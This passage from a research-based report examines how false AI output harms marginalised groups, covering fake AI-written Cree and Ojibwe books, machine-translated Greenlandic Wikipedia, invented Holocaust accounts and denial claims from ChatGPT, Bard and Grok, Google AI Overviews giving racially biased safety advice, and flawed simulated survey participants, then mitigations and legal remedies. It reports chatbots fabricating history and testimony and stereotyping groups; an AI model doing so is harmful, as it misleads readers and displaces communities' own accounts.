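An official setting can give people a second reason to believe an answer, besides its fluent wording. New York had promoted its chatbot as a source of "actionable and trusted information", according to *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out 'dangerously inaccurate' information*. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still trust the city's website and assume its lawyers have approved the answers. Similarly, a doctor may assume the hospital tested a tool before buying it, and the patient may assume the doctor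 checked the result. Bansal and colleagues mention emergency managers who tested a translation tool in the one language a colleague spoke, then used the result to judge the tool for every language.

None of the persuasion experiments described earlier compared the same false answer on a government website and in an ordinary chatbot, so they did not measure how much more people believe it when it comes from an official source.

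False output can also lose any sign that a model produced it. Bhattacharya (2026) reports in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* that AI-generated text and citations have slipped into official documents. Once an invented sentence is in a medical record or an asylum file, later readers see it under the name of a doctor or a public body. A patient or applicant who disputes it then has to contradict an institution, often without knowing that a model wrote it.

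## False statements about a group, and the loss of its own account

A false answer can also harm the people it describes, even if they never asked for it and have no case before any official. A reader who learns the wrong meaning of a Cree word, or reads about a massacre that never happened, may lose very little. But the community has to persuade other people that the version of its language or history now in circulation is false.

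### How the most common account becomes the fact

Weidinger and colleagues described a special case of misinformation in which a model presents a majority's opinion as fact. If most of the training text about an event gives the same account, the model assigns that account a high probability, whether or not it is correct. A correct account may be rare in the training text because it was passed on by word of mouth, written in a language with few speakers, or censored.

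Developers can also remove a group's account without meaning to. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of C4, a large training dataset of web pages. The analysis found that documents associated with Black and Hispanic authors were more likely to be missing, as were documents that mentioned sexual orientations using words such as "lesbian" or "gay".

The way a model picks its words can then make it give only the majority account. Suppose 80% of the texts about an event give one account and 20% give another. A model that answered in proportion to its training text would give the minority account to one reader in five, while a model that always chose the most probable answer would never give it. Most chatbots choose with some randomness, so the effect is usually weaker in practice, but it works in the same direction as common token bias, which makes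 models name frequently mentioned people and places instead of rarely mentioned ones.

A majority account can be wrong, as a dispute over Sir John Franklin's lost Arctic expedition shows. In 1854 the explorer John Rae reported what Inuit had told him about the expedition, including that the last survivors had turned to cannibalism. Charles Dickens attacked the Inuit in print as unreliable witnesses. In the 1990s, researchers found cut marks on the sailors' bones that supported the Inuit account. A language model trained on the London newspapers of the 1850s might well have repeated Dickens's claim.

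Historians have since written about the Inuit evidence at length in English, so a current model can learn it. The mechanism matters most for accounts that nobody has published. A model's answers about those accounts are also the hardest to test, because researchers need a written record to compare them with.

### Books in a language their authors do not know

Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, examined sample pages from books on Amazon that sellers offered as lists of the most common words in Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada. *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (Arppe, 2024) goes through 15 entries, eight of them verbs and seven nouns. Eight of the 15 were entirely wrong, including these:

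| Cree word | Meaning in the book | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| amisk | time | beaver |
| êkwa | thing | and |
| itêw | be | he or she speaks to someone |
| mîcisow | get | he or she has a meal |
| niteh | want | my heart |

The example sentences were no better. Some used a separate pronoun for the subject, as English does, but Cree marks the subject on the verb.

Arppe inferred that a language model had produced the books, because ChatGPT gave similar results when asked for common Cree words. This is likely but unproven. ChatGPT's lists also contradicted each other. *nīhithaw* meant "to sleep" in one list and "happy" in another, while *mīcisow* was "to eat" among the verbs and "good" among the adjectives. Someone who knows no Cree could notice the contradictions by asking ChatGPT several times, but the buyer of a book sees only one version.

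The same trade exists in other languages. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin, the Ojibwe language, for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario. She ordered a book of Ojibwe verbs from Amazon and found it full of wrong translations. Academica Group's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* lists Plains Cree, Inuktitut and Yurok among the other languages affected.

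In Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, McLeod-Shabogesic explains that the sellers invent an author, supposedly a lifelong teacher and language advocate, and change the author's name and community to suit the language. This gives a reader who might have doubted an anonymous text a second false reason to trust it. "My heart goes out to new learners who may think it's a great resource," she says. She expects them to be hurt and discouraged when they try to use what they learned.

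A bad French phrasebook does little damage to French, because learners can easily find a good one or a French speaker. Someone learning Ojibwe or Cree in a city may have neither. One embarrassing conversation can make a learner give up, which is a loss to a community trying to produce new speakers. Experts interviewed for CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) warned of similar harm from AI-generated dictionaries, history and elders' teachings. These reports don't measure how many people bought such books or gave up learning because of them, so the size of the harm is unknown.

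Amazon took down one Plains Cree book after journalists asked about it, according to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*. A spokesperson said Amazon has rules about which books it lists, whether or not AI wrote them. The fraud is profitable partly because genuine teaching is scarce. One of APTN's interviewees thought the books showed how badly people need more Indigenous language courses, especially online and in cities.

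Some Indigenous writers object to how AI obtains its material. In *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity* (Sinclair, 2026), the Anishinaabe columnist Niigaan Sinclair calls AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent. Correcting a model's errors can make this problem worse. A developer could correct a model's Cree by training it on more recordings of elders, but if the elders had not agreed, this would add to what Sinclair calls theft. Control over such recordings is therefore a separate issue from accuracy.

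### Wikipedia in small languages

Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but over two decades only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to the Wikipedia in their language. People who did not speak the language filled much of the site with machine translation. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, it included broken grammar, meaningless words and absurd claims. When Kenneth Wehr tried to save the site, he discovered that much of the text looked like Greenlandic only to people who could not read the language.

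English Wikipedia has enough editors to write and enforce rules. In March 2026 it banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from other Wikipedias. Such a rule does little for a site where hardly anyone can read the articles to check them.

The errors can also spread. Wikipedia may supply a large part of the online text in a small language, so developers use it to train translation systems and language models. Those systems learn the errors, people use the systems to produce more pages, and the next systems learn from those pages. If a language has a million words of good text online and machine translation adds half a million words of nonsense, a third of the text available to the next model is nonsense. The same half million words would make no noticeable difference to English.

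The figures are invented, and the loop is a plausible mechanism that Eurac Research describes but does not measure. A developer could break the loop by excluding the bad pages, if someone who reads the language identified them. The loop would also harm a language that is already weak. Danish dominates the island's administration and upper secondary schools, so the internet is one of the places where Greenlandic could otherwise spread.

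*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much text in larger languages comes from such tools. The paper compares how Wikipedia's language editions describe the same concepts. Its audit of 889 articles flagged those created with Wikipedia's translation tool and those created or mostly edited by accounts with bot-like names. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%) and 15% of the Hindi ones, but 7% or less in most European languages.

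An editor may have carefully corrected the translation in a flagged article, but even a perfect translation from English carries over the English account of its subject. If this were making the editions more alike, removing the flagged articles should have made them look more different. For articles on religion, the paper's measure of difference barely changed, from 0.034 to 0.032. This is some evidence against a large effect, although the figure is an average across many languages and could hide a large effect in Swahili.

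### Invented Holocaust history

A shortage of text can't explain every false account, because language models have also produced false accounts of the Holocaust, one of the most thoroughly documented crimes in history. In *AI and the Holocaust* (2024), UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, reported that ChatGPT had invented a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis supposedly killed Jews en masse in rivers and lakes. UNESCO also reported that Google's chatbot Bard had made up quotations from witnesses.

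Both inventions can help Holocaust deniers, even though neither denies the Holocaust and a reader might take both for sympathetic accounts. Deniers have long used isolated errors in testimony to cast doubt on the rest. A forged quotation also attributes words to a victim who never said them, and fewer survivors are alive each year to object.

Chatbots have repeated old lies as well as invented new events. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, denied the Holocaust on Twitter in 2016, before today's language models existed. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a claim deniers have made for decades. The two kinds of error have different causes. A model invents a drowning campaign by filling a gap with something plausible, but it could have learned the typhus claim from existing text.

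A model could avoid both errors by refusing to discuss the subject, but refusing could also do harm. Weidinger and colleagues warned that a model that gave no answer about the Holocaust, but did answer about China's Cultural Revolution, could contribute to the erasure of shared knowledge. People increasingly use chatbots as they once used encyclopedias, so what a chatbot leaves out also affects what they learn.

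### Advice about being alone with someone

In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, gave alarming advice to people who searched for phrases about being alone with members of certain groups. Journalists at Futurism reproduced the advice for *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026). When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary told them to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It also said that being alone with another person was a concern only if they felt threatened, then again suggested that they leave or call for help. They got similar advice about Indians and people from many other countries.

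The reader gets a false idea about Africans because a nationality alone was enough to bring up an emergency number, even though no sentence in that answer makes a false claim about them. The people concerned may never learn why a new colleague or neighbour seems nervous around them.

The wording of the search may be part of the cause. People who type "I'm alone with" may often be frightened, so the system could offer safety advice whatever word comes next. To find out, someone would have to run the same search for many nationalities, including Swedes and Canadians, and count how often each search produced a warning. Tangermann and Christian's examples establish that Google published the advice, but not how much more often it did so for some groups than for others.

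### Research that leaves out the people it is about

Some researchers and companies now ask a language model to answer survey or interview questions as if it were a member of a particular group. In 2023, the startup Synthetic Users advertised user research "without the users". Supporters expect simulated participants to be faster and cheaper, and to spare real people from distressing questions. In early work, models given suitable background details could reproduce the pattern of survey answers from different groups of Americans.

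Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared free-text answers from four models with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. For some groups, such as people with impaired vision, the models' answers were closer to how outsiders imagine the group than to how its members describe themselves. The models' answers also varied much less within a group than those of real people.

Both problems come from how developers train models. Web pages seldom state who wrote them, so a model learns about blindness from any text that mentions it, much of which sighted people wrote. Training also rewards likely answers over the unusual ones that show how members of a group differ. Wang and colleagues therefore doubted that newer models would solve these problems unless training changed.

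In spring 2024, Kapania and colleagues asked 19 researchers to bring the transcript of an interview they had conducted, then put similar questions to a language model playing a comparable participant. The topics included gig work, older people's use of assistive technology and transport for people with limited mobility. The researchers were initially surprised by how closely the model's stories resembled the real ones. After several more questions, they noticed that the answers lacked context and depth, but someone who had never met a real participant might have stopped asking questions before noticing this.

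These are the opinions of 19 people whose work depends on interviewing, so they had some reason to find the substitute inadequate. However, they could see the original transcripts, which few users of simulated participants could.

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), Patrick Keough asked four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, to fill in mental health questionnaires as people from 120 demographic groups. Each model answered 30 times for each group with each of two prompt styles, which gave 28,800 simulated patients. The prompts told the models to rely on real statistics about the group. Keough then compared the scores on a depression questionnaire, which run from 0 to 24, with those from a national survey of American adults.

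The simulated patients were believable individually but inaccurate as a population. Of those with raised scores, 97.3% had at least one of the two core symptoms that a diagnosis of depression requires. But 18.2% of the simulated patients reached the level at which doctors consider treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults in the national survey. Two of the three differences between racial groups also disappeared.

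| Average depression score compared with white adults | Real adults | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black adults | 0.33 points higher | 0.13 points lower |
| Hispanic adults | 0.24 points higher | 0.03 points lower |
| Asian adults | 0.76 points lower | 1.07 points lower |

Averaged across models, the simulated differences for Black and Hispanic patients were too small to distinguish from zero, but the models differed on Black patients. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 gave Black patients scores about 0.2 points higher than white patients, which is the right direction, while Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 gave them scores 0.4 and 0.6 points lower.

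A third of a point on a 24-point scale would not change anyone's treatment, but it matters to researchers who study health inequality. A study based on these patients could report that Black and Hispanic Americans are no more depressed than white Americans. Readers would take this for a finding about real people, and they could not detect the error from any single patient's answers. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that some stereotypes become visible only across many outputs.

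Keough tested cheap models from around the end of 2025, and larger ones may do better. The national survey data are from 2005 to 2018, and depression has since become more common. The models' overestimate was smaller when compared with more recent data, but it did not disappear. Keough could not make the comparison for transgender and multiracial people because no suitable national figures exist. Researchers are most tempted to simulate groups like these, which surveys have neglected, but they have no data to check the results against.

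### Is it an epistemic injustice?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that people can be wronged specifically as knowers. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful evidence a white jury refuses to believe. Dickens's treatment of the Inuit would also qualify. The other form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a society lacks the concepts a group needs to understand and explain its experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women found it hard to describe what was happening to them at work, even to each other.

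Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) applied these ideas to AI in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*. They describe four ways in which it can do this kind of wrong:

- A model repeats and spreads prejudices from its training text.
- People deliberately use a model to produce falsehoods that discredit a group.
- A model lacks the concepts to represent a group's experience, and so misdescribes it.
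- People have unequal access to knowledge, for example because a model answers better in one language than in another.

The advice about Africans fits the description of a repeated prejudice, and the gap between English and Spanish voting answers is a case of unequal access.

An obvious objection to calling any of this testimonial injustice is that Fricker's definition requires a listener who judges a speaker. When someone asks ChatGPT for Cree verbs, no Cree speaker is in the conversation to be disbelieved. On most accounts, the model also has no beliefs that could be prejudiced.

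People make the relevant judgements before and after the model answers. A developer decides which documents to leave out. A researcher simulates blind participants instead of recruiting them. This resembles what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice, where prejudice keeps people from being asked. A reader who has learned from a book that *amisk* means "time" may doubt the Cree speaker who says it means "beaver".

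Even these cases may lack the prejudice that Fricker's definition requires. The researcher may only want to save money, and the reader may trust the book because it looks professional. In 2012 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that a practice can treat speakers unjustly even if no individual is prejudiced, for instance when people judge credibility by standard grammar and only some groups have had the schooling to learn it. Language models make that problem worse because they can produce the outward signs of credibility for anyone, including the seller of a fake dictionary, while an elder with little formal schooling may still lack them. Anderson holds the people who design and maintain the practice responsible.

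Experiments are needed to find out how often readers side with a model against a member of the group. Jones and colleagues showed in their persuasion experiments that people abandon their own correct answers, but did not test whether people also stop believing someone else. Researchers could show readers a model's false statement about a community, then a correction from a person described either as a member of that community or as an outside academic. If readers believed the academic more, that would point to prejudice. If they believed neither, the main problem would be that first impressions are hard to correct, whoever corrects them.

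The wrong also differs from stereotyping, although the two often occur together. The claim that Cree people call a beaver "time" is not a stereotype, and the invented drownings were not a generalisation about Jews, but both replaced an account that the community could have given. The advice about Africans is a stereotype, but it competes with no particular testimony. Keough's simulated patients erased a real difference between groups, whereas a stereotype would usually exaggerate one.

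The idea of epistemic injustice, or injustice to people as knowers, identifies a loss that "false and harmful" does not cover and that better accuracy would not repair. Suppose simulated blind interviewees gave exactly the answers that real ones would have given. The falsehood would be gone, but Kapania and colleagues would still object, because blind people would have had no chance to refuse, to question the purpose of the study or to steer it towards something the researcher had not thought of. A sceptic might answer that an ordinary survey leaves out nearly everyone too, but each member of the group has some chance of taking part in a survey, and those who do can surprise the researcher. The loss is smaller, though, than that of being both left out and misdescribed.

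### False statements and disputed ones

All this assumes that someone can say which account is correct. Fluent speakers and linguists agree on what *amisk* means, but communities and academic researchers disagree on other questions. Many Indigenous nations in North America hold that their people have always lived on their land, while archaeologists and geneticists trace their ancestors to migrations from Asia thousands of years ago. Strong evidence supports the scientific account, so a model that gives it is not hallucinating. The model can still mislead by leaving out what a nation holds about its own origins, or by presenting a sacred account as a failed attempt at science.

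Whether a dispute is real depends on the evidence, not on how many people take each side. The Inuit account of Franklin's men was a minority view in London, but it was right. Rae's informants had spoken to people who saw the bodies, and they had objects from the expedition to show him. Holocaust denial is also a minority view, but deniers have to explain away documents, physical remains and thousands of witnesses. A model that always gave both sides would present denial as a respectable alternative. Models should state settled matters plainly. Where the evidence is thin or the question concerns meaning rather than fact, they should attribute each account to the people who hold it.

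Attribution is also a problem because a community may not have a single account. Greenland's official language is based on the west coast dialect. Speakers of Tunumiisut in the east and Inuktun in the far north have to use it at school and in official life, and some East Greenlanders see this as colonial suppression by other Greenlanders. A chatbot that reported "the Greenlandic view" of the island's language policy in flawless West Greenlandic would again leave out speakers of Tunumiisut and Inuktun.

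## What reduces the harm, and what redress exists

Developers can make models withhold doubtful answers, designers can make errors easier to notice, and courts can order corrections or compensation. But a remedy that helps the average user may do little for people who get the most false answers or have the fewest ways to check them.

### Withholding doubtful answers

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to abstain when it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested this on three OpenAI models with 50 questions, only ten of which came with enough information to answer. Without the instruction, GPT-4o answered 30% of the 50 questions when it should have abstained. With the instruction, it never did so, but it also abstained on one of the ten answerable questions.

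Hintsanen also tested a separate program that checks answers before the user sees them. It scores how well repeated answers agree, how little they change when the question is reworded, and how much of their wording appears in the supplied text. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the program blocks an answer if the average is below 0.45. It blocked no answers to the ten answerable questions. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let through 70% of the answers it should have blocked. GPT-4o had picked one source and kept to it, so its answers looked consistent and well supported. The same could happen when a community's account of an event conflicts with a more common one.

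This check may also block correct answers more often when they are about poorly documented communities. If the system finds no text to compare an answer with, the third score is zero, and the other two must add up to at least 1.35 out of 2 for the answer to pass.

This example uses invented numbers to show how such a filter could affect two groups. Suppose it withholds 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

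| Per 100 questions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the filter | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong answers without the filter | 10 | 40 |
| Right answers with the filter | 81 | 54 |
| Wrong answers with the filter | 2 | 8 |
| Answers withheld | 17 | 38 |

Group B still gets four times as many false answers as Group A, and more than twice as many of its questions go unanswered. Yet Group B gains more from the filter. It avoids 32 wrong answers and loses six right ones, while Group A avoids eight and loses nine. The filter is worthwhile for Group A only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, but it is worthwhile for Group B even if the harm is only a fifth as large as the good.

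The result also depends on whether people can get answers elsewhere. If Group A's members take their 17 unanswered questions to a lawyer who gets 90% right, they get about 15 correct answers. If Group B's members have nobody to ask, their 38 questions stay unanswered. Abstention would therefore help Group B more if the model also referred people to someone who could answer, such as a legal aid office.

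Tests that penalise wrong answers would remove the incentive to guess, but a single average score would not show which groups were getting fewer answers as a result. To show this, developers would have to publish the rates of wrong and withheld answers separately for each group.

### Detecting errors in other languages

A filter that separates right answers from wrong ones might fail in the same languages as the model. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The best detectors were small programs trained on the model's internal signals.

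On questions about capitals, Llama 70B was right 86% of the time in English and about 37% in Bengali. One detector, given a random right answer and a random wrong one, rated the right answer as more reliable 80% of the time in English and about 69% in Bengali. Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern in many of their tests and concluded that the detectors' performance drops much less than the models' does.

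This comparison makes the detectors look better than they are, because a detector that guessed would score 50%, not zero. The detector's advantage over guessing fell from 30 points to 19, a loss of more than a third. The model's accuracy fell by 57%, so the detector still declined less than the model, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw scores. On multiple-choice questions about the humanities, the difference disappears. In Bengali, the models and the detectors both lost an average of about 60% of their advantage over guessing.

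Detectors trained only on English did much worse. On the questions about capitals, one type averaged about 56% in Bengali and 52% in Urdu, little better than chance. Training on all five languages raised these scores to about 71% and 67%. To add a detector to a service in Urdu, a company therefore needs questions with known answers in Urdu, and it has to train a new detector for each model.

The study may overstate how often the models were wrong. It marked an answer right only if it contained the expected spelling, although people may spell a foreign name several ways in Bengali or Urdu. Both languages also have far more speakers than Dinka or Cree, so the results may not apply to smaller languages.

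A detector cannot supply the missing knowledge either. If only 37% of a model's answers in Bengali are right, a perfect detector would still leave 63 of every 100 questions unanswered.

### Hiding who is asking

Some users get a worse answer because of who they seem to be. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* describes a way to prevent this. The system looks for statements about the user's identity, checks whether the answer depends on them, and removes the irrelevant ones before the model answers. It can then adapt the answer's style to the user, but discards the adapted version if the meaning has changed.

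Across 18 identities, four tests and three open models, the method reduced differences in performance between identities by 77% on average, though most of the differences were small to begin with. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy for each identity differed from the average by 0.89 percentage points without the method and 0.15 with it. Its overall accuracy with the method was 80.5%, almost the same as when the question contained no identity, so the method did not reduce the differences by making the answers worse. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity was less reliable, and increased the differences by 32% on a test of harmful requests.

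The 18 identities covered education, religion, race, employment, age and gender, but not disability, migration status or command of English. The method also leaves dialect and halting grammar unchanged. It may suit assistants that store explicit notes about their users, but the researchers did not test it on one.

Removing personal details can also change the question. The system wrongly deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Reviewers agreed with 98.8% of 500 rewritten questions, but these came from a test where the user's identity seldom affects the answer. For an asylum applicant, the answer may depend on nationality and date of arrival, and a good assistant would ask for them.

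### Making errors easier to notice

Readers might accept fewer wrong answers if they could see the model's level of confidence, its sources, or the arguments against its answer. In the experiments described earlier, wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped Americans judge which answers were right, and two-sided explanations may have slightly reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

The small trial by Chen, Iyer and Pavel is more relevant because its participants were blind. They caught far more false statements when they heard where several descriptions of the same image conflicted.

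A plainer tone in AI responses might help older users most. In an experiment described in *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), the tone of responses influenced people's decisions, and older users were especially susceptible. Expressions of doubt also need testing in each language, since the same people relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English.

Sources help only people who can read and judge them. A Somali speaker who can't read English may be able to use a link to a government page in English only by showing it to an adviser. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues warn in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) that references can even increase misplaced trust, because readers may assume the system has already done the checking.

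General disclaimers help less because they apply to every answer and don't identify which ones are likely to be wrong. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell collected examples from several companies in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). In its notice for Gemini, Google told users to double-check answers, then warned that the double-check feature could also make mistakes.

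*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes replacing the chatbot's single authoritative voice with several personas, to encourage reflection and expose users to different views. This might help with disputed history, but it is less suitable for a filing deadline, where only one answer is right. Personas running on the same model could also all repeat the same error.

### Tools that are not chatbots

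Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues argue that developers should build more tools for specific tasks, with defined inputs and results that users can inspect. A tool for asylum applications could start by requiring the date of arrival, so applicants would not need to know that the date mattered.

Someone has to build and update such a tool for each set of rules and each language, whereas a chatbot can attempt any question. A mistake in the tool would also affect everyone who used it. But a lawyer can check a fixed set of rules once, which isn't possible when a chatbot writes a new answer for each user.

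The paper acknowledges that conversation suits some disabled people, language learners and others who struggle with ordinary computer interfaces. A blind person might find a voice assistant easier to use than the sliders and visual controls the paper suggests as alternatives. A combined design could let a chatbot collect the facts in the user's own language, then use fixed rules to work out the deadline. The user would still need to check that the chatbot had recorded the facts correctly.

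This position paper does not measure whether such tools reduce harm, but it suggests a practical way for governments to encourage them, by requiring transparent, task-specific systems when they buy AI for public services. New York could have applied such a rule before it launched its chatbot.

### Community control of data and tests

Some communities build language technology themselves. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked people to read Māori sentences aloud and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a speech recognition system, which it says later reached about 92% accuracy. It regards itself as the guardian of the data rather than the owner, and licenses it only for uses that benefit Māori.

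Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, works with speakers of those languages to create datasets and tests. In *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), Adelani and colleagues studied news translation for 16 African languages and found that further training on a few thousand good translations could substantially improve an existing model. This suggests that a community can improve a model for its language without needing as much text as English has.

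These results concern speech recognition and translation, so they do not show that community control reduces false answers from chatbots. But speakers of a language can catch faults that would make a test of those answers meaningless. When Datta and colleagues prepared their questions, some translation systems turned the name of a company, Future Shop, into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A model could then have failed because of the mistranslation, even if it could answer the original question correctly.

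One objection to community control is that it shifts unpaid work onto the people whom the errors harm. A detector like those described above needs about 2,000 questions with known answers for each kind of question. If checking each answer took two minutes, a figure invented for illustration, checking all 2,000 would take about 67 hours. In a language with few fluent speakers, many of them elderly, those speakers might have to take that time from teaching.

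Paying people more than a token wage would answer part of the objection. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues describe workers in Kenya, Uganda and India who earned $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual material for OpenAI. They call for enforceable labour protections, public investment in computing, and a role for affected communities in governing AI.

A community's control over its recordings also includes the right to keep them from AI companies. Doing so may leave general chatbots worse at the community's language, and some members might want the better chatbot. Outsiders cannot settle that choice on accuracy alone.

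### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose that the law require companies to reduce "careless speech" from their models. They define this as text that answers a factual question with apparent authority but without enough care for the truth. It may contain invented facts, leave out vital context, rely on a single school of thought, or give no sign of doubt. The definition therefore covers an answer that omits the asylum deadline as well as a false Cree translation.

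"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" identifies some duties of truthfulness in European law, but only for particular sectors, professions and public institutions. Careless speech is hard to fit into compensation law because much of its harm is gradual and spread across many people, like environmental damage, and no single person can easily prove a loss.

The University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) describes a proposal that would require companies to disclose their training data and their models' limitations, build fact-checking and confidence scores into their products, and use more varied and representative sources. Confidence scores would help marginalised users only if the scores were accurate for the subjects those users ask about and the languages they use.

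The proposal relies on open, democratic processes to bring models closer to the truth. These processes may not protect a small group whose account most people reject. For example, a vote in London in 1854 would probably have gone against the Inuit account of Franklin's expedition.

Li and colleagues warn against making accuracy the main goal of regulation. Like Weidinger and colleagues, they argue that people check a model's answers less when the model is more accurate. They call the resulting danger the accuracy paradox. They still want more accurate models, along with clearer expressions of uncertainty and a wider range of sources.

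The formula for expected harm shows that the paradox has limits. Suppose the share of false answers falls from 2% to 0.2%, and users previously believed and failed to catch a quarter of the errors. Even if they now believed every error and caught none, the harm per answer would fall by 60%, provided each uncaught error did as much harm as before. For total harm to rise, they would have to ask more than two and a half times as many questions or use the model for riskier decisions.

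People who could rarely check answers have less checking to give up when a model becomes more accurate. If they already missed 80% of errors, the same improvement would reduce their harm per answer by at least 87.5%. Greater accuracy could therefore help them more reliably than it helps people who would stop checking, as long as accuracy improves on the questions they ask and in the languages they use.

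If regulators judge a model against one approved set of answers, its developer may make it avoid minority accounts, even where the evidence is unsettled. This objection to a single standard of truth is stronger for history than for vaccine doses or court deadlines.

### Defamation and groups

Defamation law protects the reputation of identifiable people and organisations. A Somali shopkeeper may be able to sue if a chatbot falsely accuses him by name of a crime, but he usually can't if it accuses Somalis in general, because readers would not take the statement to be about him in particular. Without this limit, millions of people could sue over one sentence. American courts make an exception when a group is so small that the accusation seems to refer to each member, often about 25 people or fewer.

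Recent lawsuits over AI output fit this pattern. In the typical case, according to the law firm Benesch, a chatbot makes a false statement about a real person. Even then, the claimant must show that the company was at fault. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that courts traditionally ask what the speaker knew or intended, which makes little sense for software. They may instead ask whether the company designed the model recklessly or failed to correct an error after a complaint.

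Courts have disagreed about whether warnings protect companies. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that in May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a federal lawsuit. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court reasoned that the user knew ChatGPT might invent things, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact. The ruling leaves open what happens when a reader does not know this. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also considers the role of disclaimers and reasonable reliance an important question after the case.

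A court in Munich took a different view in June 2026, in a case publishers brought over false statements in Google's AI Overviews. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the court attributed the statements directly to Google and held that a warning to check them was not enough. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* reports that the judges thought the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to verify every statement. This reasoning would also help people who cannot check them. But the court issued only a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

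In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a claim that Google's chatbot Bard had spread false accusations of sexual assault about him (Claims Journal, 2026). The judge did not decide whether Google was liable. Like Walters and the publishers, Starbuck could point to statements about himself, which a Cree speaker who objects to a false dictionary usually cannot do.

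### Other legal routes

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to correct it. An asylum applicant who knew about a mistranslated sentence in their file could use this right to correct it. Li and colleagues explain that the right works less well against a chatbot, which composes a new answer each time and may have no stored record to correct. In one case they mention, ChatGPT invented a story that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. He can invoke his rights over personal data, but those rights usually don't cover a false statement about a whole people, because it usually isn't personal data.

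The GDPR also restricts important decisions that software makes without a person. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A claimant could try to make the same argument about an AI summary, even if a caseworker read it before deciding.

People who act on false information from an organisation's own chatbot may have a simpler claim. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a discount after his flight. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. That was a small claim over a measurable loss, and it would be harder to compensate someone who missed the chance to apply for asylum because of a chatbot's error.

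The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software. They allow compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination on its own. Someone injured by a false medical answer may therefore have a claim, but someone who loses a benefit because of a false answer may not.

Discrimination law suits group harm better because it compares how different groups fare. European law can prohibit a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify it. A claimant would need evidence like the comparison of voting answers in English and Spanish, and would have to show that the difference between languages disadvantaged an ethnic group.

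American courts have allowed some group claims about AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let job applicants aged 40 and over pursue a collective claim that Workday's software discriminated against them. That case concerns how the software screened applicants, not whether it gave false information.

Claims about language face a further obstacle in the United States. In a 2001 case about Alabama's English-only driving tests, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under the federal civil rights rules that bar publicly funded bodies from using practices with unequal effects. That left enforcement to the federal government, and in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give cases about unequal effects low priority. A Spanish speaker who gets worse answers than an English speaker from a city's chatbot may therefore have no federal claim unless they can show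 that the city intended to discriminate.
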